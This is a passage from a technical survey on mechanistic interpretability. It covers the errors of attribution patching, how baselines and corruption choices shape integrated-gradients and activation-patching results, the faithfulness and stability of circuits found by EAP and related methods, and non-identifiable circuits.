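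The factor $(a' - a)$ can also add structure to the scores. If researchers randomized only the upper layers, the activation differences in the lower layers would stay the same, and components with large differences would still tend to get large scores in absolute value. Many users of attribution patching take absolute values before averaging over prompts. Taking absolute values is what made IG look insensitive to the weights of image classifiers.

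Researchers can check whether the similarity between the trained and randomized models' scores is a mistake by running the real patches on the randomized model too. If large activation differences also have large measured effects there, the scores should be similar. With pixel maps, researchers had to argue about what a correct map for a random network would look like.

Basic attribution patching uses the true gradient, so it does not share the failure of guided backpropagation, but variants that alter the backward pass could. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes one such variant, relevance patching (RelP), which keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation. Sixt and colleagues found that some rules in this family lose nearly all information from the later layers while others do not, so each rule needs its own check.

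The measured effect is only the effect of replacing one particular value with another. It depends on the second prompt, and it can miss a component that matters. GPT-2 Small has backup heads that take over when an earlier head fails, so patching the earlier head may have little effect. Nanda points out that the gradient estimate may still give the earlier head a large score, and he considers this error useful.

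### Saturation

Suppose the output is $\sigma(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$, the sigmoid function, which is nearly flat when $a$ is large. The clean activation is 6 and the patched one is −2. The real change is

$$\sigma(-2) - \sigma(6) = 0.119 - 0.998 = -0.878$$

The slope at $a = 6$ is 0.00247, so the gradient estimate is $-8 \times 0.00247 = -0.020$. This is more than 40 times too small, and a researcher would probably discard this component.

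Averaging the slope along the path repairs the estimate. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$(a' - a)\int_0^1 \sigma'\big(a + t(a' - a)\big)\, dt = \sigma(a') - \sigma(a)$$

so the average over the whole path gives exactly the measured change. A few points come close. At $a = 5, 3, 1$ and $-1$, the slopes are 0.007, 0.045, 0.197 and 0.197. Their mean is 0.111, which gives an estimate of −0.890. This is integrated gradients applied to an activation, with the value from the other prompt as the baseline.

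The same pair of prompts can give a good estimate when patching in one direction and a useless one in the other. The slope at $a = -2$ is 0.105, so patching in 6 from there gives an estimate of +0.840, close to the true +0.878.

Attention produces this situation in practice. A head uses the softmax function to turn its scores for the earlier tokens into weights that sum to 1. If only one token's score varies, softmax reduces to a sigmoid, so a head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token is on the flat part of the curve. Kramár and colleagues found many missed components of this kind among the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its scores. To address this, they recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward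 passes.

A badly chosen metric can make every attribution patching score zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, give the example of KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output distribution is from the original one. The divergence is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so the unpatched run is at a minimum, where the gradients used to compute the scores are all zero.

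### Cancelling effects and large patches

A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects may have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total effect is 0.1. A gradient estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of $1.0 - 0.99 = 0.01$, which is a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the results. A component whose effects cancelled then gets a larger estimate in the passes that block one of the cancelling effects. On Pythia-12B, an open model, this raised three neurons that the basic method had ranked far too low. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as cancellation would predict. The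 third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among indirect paths. The method helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

AtP\*, the method with both repairs, is a filter. Researchers rank the components by their estimates and then run real patches from the top of the list down. This corrects inflated estimates but does not find components that the filter missed. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the remaining components and compare the average effects of subsets with and without each component. If the effects of separate patches roughly add up, this gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect that the filter could have missed. They evaluated only how well the methods rank components, not how close the estimated sizes were to the real ones.

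Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching in GPT-2 Small. The estimates were good for attention heads and most layer outputs, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. He expects a linear approximation to work best for small changes, whereas patching the whole residual stream at a position replaces everything the model has computed there.

LayerNorm makes attribution patching less accurate for large patches. It rescales the residual stream to a fixed length before each layer uses it, so changing only the stream's length has no effect. The gradient is therefore zero along the stream's current direction, and the estimate omits any part of the patch in that direction. Suppose the old and new streams are perpendicular and equally long, and the patch should move the logit difference from −3 to +3. The estimate includes the 3 gained by adding the new content but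 not the 3 gained by removing the old content, so it is half the true change even if everything else in the network is linear. Small patches mostly avoid this error because one head's output is usually close to perpendicular to the rest of the stream.

### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimates with real patches in models of up to 9 billion parameters. They took the five components with the largest real effects and measured the average error of their estimates as a percentage of the range of real effects. They also tested a correction that adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

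$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \delta \cdot \nabla M + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} H\, \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. One additional backward pass gives the product $H\delta$, so nobody has to compute the whole matrix. A multi-step version divides the path into short steps and corrects each one. These are some of the errors, in percent:

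| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | IG, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

Zhang and Wang did not run IG on the two largest models, where it would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task.

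The sigmoid example shows why a single correction for curvature may not be enough. At $a = 6$, the correction changes the estimate only from −0.020 to −0.098, because the curve's slope and curvature are both close to zero there. On Pythia-410M, the single correction overshot and doubled the error.

The results on factual prompts are harder to explain. Averaging the gradient along a component's own path must recover the patched effect exactly if enough points are used, yet ten points left an error of 40% on Gemma-2-2B. Either the metric changes very abruptly along the path, or the gradient and the patch measure slightly different quantities. Until the cause is known, the good results on IOI are weak evidence about other tasks.

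Zhang and Wang also argue that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They conclude that earlier local fixes, including those in AtP\*, address the wrong quantity. But they left AtP\* out of their main comparison because it works on different units, so they have not shown that it does worse.

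They offer a warning sign for bad estimates, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{T} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

In the sigmoid example this is about 4. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. It also caught head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, which belongs to the known IOI circuit. Real patching ranked this head 7th, while attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th.

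Averaging over more prompts does not necessarily remove the errors. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt, and that on a single prompt many components' errors share a sign. They used these patterns to correct the estimates. For each layer, they ran 256 real patches, some on a sample of components with both small and large estimates and the rest on the components with the largest estimates. They then shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the median error in the sample. On the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this left 17 to 26% less error than spending the same computing time on real patches of only the components with the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover about 1% of a layer's neurons, the reduction was 14 to 18%.

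The sample must be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned on earlier prompts were also unreliable. They reduced the error of average effects by 75 to 79% on factual prompts, but raised it by 52% for one model on IOI.

Attribution patching can estimate real effects well in one model and poorly in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared its estimates with the effects of real patches in two models that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. The safeguard that takes the least compute is to run real patches on a sample of components in the model under study.

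### From component scores to circuits

Researchers often use these scores to select a circuit. In edge attribution patching (EAP), Syed and colleagues scored the connections between components, or edges, and kept the highest-scoring ones. They tested EAP on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. EAP matched the known circuits best on two tasks, and ACDC, an earlier method that tests edges by real patching, did better on the third.

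EAP did well even though its scores were poor estimates. On one task, completing the documentation of Python functions, the estimated and real effects had an $R^2$ of only 0.27. Syed and colleagues inferred from the line of best fit, which had a slope of 0.531, that EAP makes effects look twice as large as they are, but noise in the estimates could also produce that slope. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and when two sets of scores with that correlation are equally spread out, the regression line has a slope of about 0.52. EAP did overestimate the effect for the outliers that Syed and colleagues examined individually, because the metric changed quickly at the start of the path and then levelled off.

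Matching a known circuit is also a weak test. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) measured whether circuits reproduce the model's behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-made IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. On subject-verb agreement, the EAP circuit overlapped heavily with the one from real patching but performed much worse, probably because it lacked one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP layer.

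The same paper proposed EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. It usually moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other, so all activations change together. This takes little compute because the same series of runs gives estimates for every edge, but the estimates are no longer exact as in the sigmoid example, where only the patched activation moved. Another version moves the activations themselves, layer by layer, which takes more compute.

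Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared these methods on a common benchmark. They define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. To ablate a component, they usually replace its activation with the one from the second prompt. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model. They average the distance between $f$ and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better. They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, and measured how well each method's scores separate its edges from the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. These are the results for the settings in which real edge patching was affordable:

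| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Real edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

EAP-IG with moving inputs did best on average over the whole benchmark. Surprisingly, real patching did worse than its approximations in three of the four columns. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They used fewer examples for real patching because it is slow, and patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many at once. Neither reason obviously explains real patching's score of 0.28, which means that it tended to rank the true edges below the others.

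Accurately estimating the effect of each patch is not enough to find a good circuit. If either of two heads can produce the answer on its own, corrupting one at a time has no effect, so a method that measured both effects perfectly would leave both heads out of the circuit.

Matryoshka Attribution avoids this problem by learning the scores from interventions on many components at once. At each training step, Arora and colleagues choose a random circuit size $k$, keep the $k$ highest-scoring components mostly intact, and blend the rest with activations from the second prompt. They then adjust the scores to preserve the original answer. They prove that the gradient in the first training step is a form of input × gradient, and that the expected scores after one step of plain gradient descent are a form of IG. Training therefore starts with the same calculation as attribution patching and then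 corrects it by testing whole sets of components.

In September 2026 it led the *MIB* leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The leaderboard averages $f$ itself over circuit sizes, so circuits that matched the model at every size would score 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits' logit differences were, on average, several times as large as the full model's. Such circuits contain components that promote the right answer but lack those that suppress it in the full model, so they do not reproduce the model's behavior faithfully.

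Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it. A random ordering of components scores about 0.25 because the largest circuits contain nearly everything. They therefore added a measure of how often a circuit still prefers the right answer, which cannot exceed 1 and gives small circuits more weight.

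## How results change with the baseline, the prompts and the settings

Even an exact activation patching result depends on the prompt that supplied the new value, just as an IG result depends on its baseline. Image researchers encountered this problem first, with black pixels.

### Black pixels and shifted inputs

As the MNIST results showed, IG with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero. If a network recognizes a black cat by its fur, the fur still scores zero. A white baseline would do the same to white pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article on image classifiers, treats the baseline as a choice researchers have to make, and links each option to an assumption about what it means for a pixel to be missing.

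A function of two inputs is enough to show the effect. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and explain its value at $(1, 1)$. The gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$ the path is $(t, t)$, and from $(1, 0)$ it is $(1, t)$, which gives

$$\text{from } (0,0):\quad \Big(\int_0^1 t\,dt,\ \int_0^1 t\,dt\Big) = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

$$\text{from } (1,0):\quad \Big(0 \cdot \int_0^1 t\,dt,\ 1 \cdot \int_0^1 1\,dt\Big) = (0,\ 1)$$

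Both pairs add up to 1, the difference between $f(1,1)$ and the value at the baseline. Both inputs are missing from the baseline $(0, 0)$ and share the credit equally, while only $x_2$ is missing from $(1, 0)$, so it gets all the credit. Both pairs are valid, but a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell which baseline was used.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, found a case that is harder to excuse. They took an MNIST classifier for pixels from 0 to 1 and built a second one for the same images with pixels from −1 to 0. The weights are identical. Only the first-layer biases differ, and they cancel the shift $m$:

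$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{T} m$$

The two networks give the same output for every image and have the same gradients, so their gradient maps match, but their gradient × input maps do not. Gradient × input gives no credit to pixels with a value of 0, which are the black background in the first encoding and the white strokes of the digit in the second. IG maps with an all-zero baseline also differed. When the baseline was a uniform image of the darkest pixel value, IG gave the same map for both networks because the baseline shifted with the data. But when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern instead of a uniform shift, the checkers appeared in the IG maps too.

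A researcher who knows about the checkered pattern can fix the problem by adding the same pattern to the baseline. Then $(x + m) - (\bar{x} + m) = x - \bar{x}$, and the map stays the same. A baseline defined by fixed numbers can lose its meaning when someone changes how the data is encoded, as happened here when a uniformly dark image no longer meant "blank" after the checkers were added.

### Missing words

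Text has no obvious baseline equivalent to a black image. As Kindermans and colleagues note, IG's inventors suggested an embedding of all zeros. Other options are the embeddings of a mask token, a token for unknown words, or the padding token that fills up short inputs. A model may treat each differently. For example, BERT learned during training that a mask token marks a word to be guessed, while a zero embedding usually corresponds to no token. A poor choice is also harder to notice in text than in an image, where the map can show a checkered pattern.

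The problem of shifted inputs has an exact counterpart in GPT-2, which adds a token embedding $e_i$ and a learned position vector $p_i$ before its first layer. Suppose someone adds a fixed vector $m$ to every token embedding and subtracts it from every position vector. The sums do not change, since $(e_i + m) + (p_i - m) = e_i + p_i$. GPT-2 also uses the token embeddings to compute its logits, but there the shift changes every logit by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities and the differences between logits as they were. The altered model therefore behaves identically on every text. Yet if $g_i$ is the gradient of a logit difference, the gradient × input score of token $i$ becomes

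$$(e_i + m) \cdot g_i = e_i \cdot g_i + m \cdot g_i$$

One could raise or lower the scores by choosing $m$, without changing any prediction. IG from a zero embedding has the same weakness. Using a real token's embedding as the baseline avoids it, because the shift applies to both the input and the baseline and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This is a good reason to prefer a token over a vector of zeros, though it doesn't determine which token to use.

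Researchers face the same choice when they test an attribution, since a deletion test also needs a way to make words absent. Jantsch and colleagues set embeddings to zero, while Zafar and colleagues inserted the unknown-word symbol. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much this choice matters. They took seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and scored tokens by attention or by gradients. They then kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other examples, which they call retrieval infill. Their measure of how much of the prediction survives is

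$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(x_{\text{kept}}) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction and $\varnothing$ is an empty input. In their example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, against 0.50 for an empty input. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72 after deletion and 0.61 after infill, so the same two words preserve 79% or 39% of the prediction.

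Basu and Chakraborty compared each result with those for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats, so 50% is no better than chance. These are some of the results on IMDB and on e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another:

| Model, data and scores | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI, attention | 86.4 | 42.6 |
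| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI, gradient | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.2, IMDB, attention | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Qwen-2.5, e-SNLI, attention | 77.3 | 77.5 |

For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, attention and gradients looked equally good with deletion, but with infill, attention did worse than chance. On the long IMDB reviews, infill usually gave a higher win rate than deletion, probably because deleting most of a review leaves little that resembles normal text.

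But these are the extremes. On the shorter texts, the median gap between the two procedures was only 1.7 percentage points in the comparisons of attention scores. Changing the procedure moved the win rate across the paper's 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. Basu and Chakraborty also report that explanations did worse than random tokens in 18 of 56 deletion tests, but several of those win rates were between 45 and 50%, and only two were below 40%. These results are a reason to run more than one procedure, because the large reversals are hard to predict, but they don't show that deletion results are usually wrong.

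### The second prompt as a baseline

In activation patching, the second prompt serves as the baseline. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two common ways of making this prompt in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Token replacement swaps a key word for a similar one, so "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". Gaussian noise keeps the words but adds random numbers to their embeddings, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings.

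One study compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, adding noise and replacing tokens, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts. In the corrupted run, it restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at the last token of the subject. With noise, the restored performance peaked clearly around layer 16, which fits an earlier claim that facts are retrieved in the model's early and middle MLP layers. With token replacement, the peak almost disappeared. Across windows of different sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement.

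Noise and token replacement also picked out different attention heads on IOI, the task with John and Mary. In GPT-2 Small, head 10 in layer 0 helps by detecting a repeated name. Zhang and Nanda used three metrics, and with noise, two of them marked this head as harmful. They suspect that noise damages the model's normal processing as well as removing information. The name mover heads, which copy a name to the output, normally give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After token replacement, their attention pattern was the same but with the two names swapped. After noise, their attention was split between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

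Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement where suitable words exist, but they do not say that results obtained with noise are illusory. Token replacement gave a sharper peak than noise in some arithmetic tasks. Noise, like a zero embedding, can be criticized for putting the model in a state that no ordinary text produces.

The results also depended on which names Zhang and Nanda replaced. Patching missed most of the three name mover heads when they changed the second mention of the repeated name, but almost every variant found all three when they changed the first two names in the sentence. They think the first change mostly traces which of the two names is repeated, while the second traces the names themselves.

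The choice of metric can also cause a component to be missed. GPT-2 Small has two heads that lower the logit of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. After token replacement, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that on average. The threshold for a negative effect on probability was −0.027, and one of the two heads was missed because its effect was only −0.022. The logit difference has no such limit, and they detected both heads when they used it.

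Researchers have to make similar choices when they test a whole circuit by ablating the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six:

- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to insert corrupted values into a clean run or the reverse
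- whether to ablate the circuit itself or everything outside it

They surveyed seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices. They also tested three published circuits, including the one for IOI, and concluded that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to changes that seem minor.

How important a component looks depends on the value that replaces its output. Suppose a component adds 5 to the logit difference on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half. Replacing its output with zero lowers the result by 5 or 3, so the component looks essential. Replacing it with its mean, 4, changes the result by only 1 in either direction, and replacing it with the value from a prompt of the other kind changes the result by 2. Mean ablation and replacement from another prompt remove only what varies across the prompts. If every prompt in a dataset calls for a name, these ablations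 leave intact much of the processing that makes the model expect a name, and a circuit can pass the test without including that processing. Zero ablation removes it too, so the circuit has to supply it.

Two tests of whether a circuit is sufficient can also differ in how strict they are. In one, researchers run the clean prompt and corrupt every connection outside the circuit, so information about the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. In the other, they run the corrupted prompt and insert clean values into the circuit's components. Miller and colleagues point out that in this second test, clean information can leave the circuit and travel along other connections, which may contribute to the answer.

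### When a different answer means a different question

One reply to these findings is that a counterfactual is part of the question. "Why 'Mary' rather than 'John'?" and "Why 'Mary' rather than a word that is not a name?" have different correct answers, and researchers use a different second prompt to investigate each. Miller and colleagues take this view of ablation, arguing that the procedure partly defines the task for which a circuit is optimal. On this view, dependence on the baseline is a defect only when researchers do not state the baseline, or when they describe the result as *the* circuit for a behaviour.

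The reply fits the product example and the name mover heads, where changing a different word traced different information. It fits noise less well. "Which components matter when the embeddings are scrambled this much?" is a definite question, but researchers who use noise usually want to know where the model stores a fact. The reply does not explain the shifted MNIST inputs, where the scores changed even though the images, the predictions and the intended meaning of the baseline stayed the same.

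A result is less trustworthy if it varies when researchers change something that should not change the question they are asking. The clearest example is drawing another sample of the same kind of prompts.

### Resampling the prompts and changing the settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. For GPT-2 Small, they patched the edges between components one by one on individual prompts, which gives the exact effect of each edge. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts divided by the size of its average effect, was often about 0.5 for these exact effects and often above 1 for the gradient estimates from EAP. The estimates were smaller than the exact effects and varied less in absolute terms, but more relative to their averages.

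The variation in the exact effects is a property of the model, since no estimation is involved. This variation alone does not make an average unreliable. The standard error of an average over $n$ prompts is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so with 100 prompts, a coefficient of variation of 0.5 gives a standard error of 5% of the average, and a coefficient of 1 gives 10%. An error of this size hardly matters for an edge with a very large effect, but it matters a great deal for edges close to the cut-off, and only a few of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges can be selected.

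To see the effect on circuits, Méloux and colleagues extracted them repeatedly with EAP-IG. They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model completes a span of years with a later year. They varied the data in three ways. In the bootstrap, they drew 100 new datasets from the original one, with repetition. They also generated fresh datasets of the same kind, and they paraphrased the prompts. They compared two circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. These are the average values:

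| Model and task | Bootstrap | Fresh data | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
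| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The perfect score for GPT-2 on agreement is weak evidence of stability, because with the usual settings that circuit had only one edge. When circuits are small, a single differing edge also lowers the index a lot. Two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge share six of the eight edges found in either, which gives an index of 0.75. This is below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

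Bootstrapping is meant to imitate drawing fresh data, so it is odd that it gave much lower overlaps than fresh data did. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, so it has less variety, but this seems unlikely to explain a drop from 0.86 to 0.39 for the same model and task. The bootstrap circuits were also of lower quality. For Llama on IOI, they disagreed with the full model's prediction on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from fresh data. Something besides the resampling probably differed between the two experiments.

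The low overlaps for Llama therefore come largely from circuits that did not work well, so their instability is not surprising. GPT-2 on IOI is better evidence of instability, because its bootstrap circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts, yet two of them still shared only about two thirds of their combined edges.

Changing the settings had a larger effect than changing the data. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations of the method, which differed in how they estimated scores and combined them across prompts, and in which values they patched in. For Llama Instruct on greater-than, one configuration gave a circuit of 10 edges and another a circuit of 28, with three edges in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086). On IOI, the lowest Jaccard index with the most typical circuit was 0.071, or one shared edge.

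Six of the seven greater-than circuits nevertheless had almost the same error, between 0.19 and 0.20. They may be equally good descriptions of one computation, or the measure may barely respond to which edges a circuit contains. On IOI, five circuits with 3 to 12 edges all had an error of 0.69. Testing a circuit with no edges would show whether these circuits contribute anything.

Méloux and colleagues extracted 330 circuits for the greater-than task from GPT-2 Small while varying many settings at once. Only 464 edges ever appeared in a circuit, and seven appeared in more than 70% of them, including the edge from the MLP in layer 10 to the output. They acknowledge that the Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so it could hide a stable core of edges when the others vary.

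### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for such a core using a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and should continue with "D". They sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and added a mixed sample as a control. They extracted circuits with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time if patching them has little effect. Three runs for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

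The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. This difference did not appear to mean that the models copy rare words by a separate mechanism, because edges found in only one frequency band also helped on the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Patching activations between bands also indicated that the internal representations were interchangeable. Repeated extractions within one band similarly produced circuits that had different edges but computed the same thing.

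A negative result like this could mean that the tests cannot detect differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules, where a cue determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from memory. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in all six. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave the same result as the copying task.

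They also found that the usual way of testing circuits hides the problem. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit, so they test many edges that the method did not select. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, at least one circuit must have scored 15% or less on the stricter test, and recovering 99% of such a circuit's performance would not be impressive.

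The study used a simple task, copying, and did not look for specialization at particular token positions or in features within a component. It still weakens the most alarming reading of the results from Méloux and colleagues. A low Jaccard index shows that a list of edges is unreliable, but not that the model's computation varies or that nothing can be established about it. Researchers can learn more by testing each circuit on the data that produced the others.

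High overlap can be just as misleading. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. They generated the proofs from fixed rules, so they knew exactly which rules each problem required. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap was low, and sometimes close to that of a random selection, when measured by groups of connections, but it was high when measured by the ten highest-scoring attention heads.

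Much of the second result came from ties. When many heads have equal scores, a fixed rule for choosing among them can select the same heads in both models. Suppose that the same 40 heads tie for ten places in both models, and the rule takes them in numerical order. Both models then yield the same ten heads. If the researcher breaks the ties at random, the two lists share $10 \times 10 / 40 = 2.5$ heads on average. When Sheng and Fu randomized the choice among tied heads, the overlap fell sharply. Shared black pixels inflated the similarity of saliency maps on MNIST in much the same way, because that agreement also came from the procedure rather than from what the networks had learned.

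Another claim in the same study is more convincing than the overlap figures because it rests on an intervention as well as on a comparison of lists. Sheng and Fu further trained models with reinforcement learning on problems that combine several rules, such as proving "$p$ and $q$, or $r$". The models that improved most had the largest share of components that were in the circuit for the combined problem but not in the circuits for its individual rules. Ablating these extra components in a sparse model lowered its accuracy on the combined problems but mostly preserved it on the single-rule ones.

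### When two pathways each suffice

More data reduces the variation caused by a small sample, but some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. Statisticians call an explanation non-identifiable when the kind of evidence collected cannot single it out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1:

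$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B$$

To test a circuit, the researcher sets the nodes outside it to 0 and checks whether the output is still correct. The circuit $\{A\}$ passes because $Y = A = X$ when $B$ is 0. The circuit $\{B\}$ passes for the same reason, and $\{A, B\}$ passes too. Only the empty circuit fails, because it always gives 0. The other three are perfectly faithful, however many inputs the researcher tries.

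Preferring the smallest circuit rules out $\{A, B\}$, the only one that includes both pathways, and leaves a tie between the other two. No general preference can break this tie, because swapping the names of $A$ and $B$ leaves the model unchanged. In practice, the result depends on the procedure. If a method removes components one at a time and starts with $A$, removing $A$ changes nothing, but $B$ can then no longer be removed, so the method returns $\{B\}$. Starting with $B$ gives $\{A\}$. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that their circuits differ for a similar reason, with small changes in the data tipping the choice between redundant edges.

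Intervening on single nodes resolves the ambiguity in this example. The researcher sets $A$ to a chosen value and compares the model's output with each circuit's prediction. A circuit without $A$ predicts that the intervention will have no effect.

| Input and intervention | Model | $\{A\}$ | $\{B\}$ | $\{A, B\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X = 0$, set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
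| $X = 1$, set $A$ to 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |

The wrong predictions are in bold. Setting $A$ to 1 rules out $\{B\}$, and setting it to 0 rules out $\{A\}$, so only $\{A, B\}$ is left. The last row is also an ordinary patching experiment, which on its own gives $A$ a score of zero. Comparing the same measurement with the prediction of circuit $\{A\}$ gives evidence against that circuit.

Adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. When several remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting them all. The example is easy because its two pathways are known in advance. In a large network, a redundant pathway may operate only in some contexts, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small do, and researchers do not know beforehand which interventions would reveal it.

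## What an attribution graph takes from the model and what from its replacement

Circuits found by patching consist of parts of the model itself, such as attention heads and the connections between them. These parts are hard to label because one head or neuron often has several unrelated roles. An attribution graph uses units called features, which are easier to label. But the features usually belong to a second network that researchers trained to imitate the model, so the graph can be wrong about the model even if every number in it is correct for the second network.

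### Building a graph for one prompt

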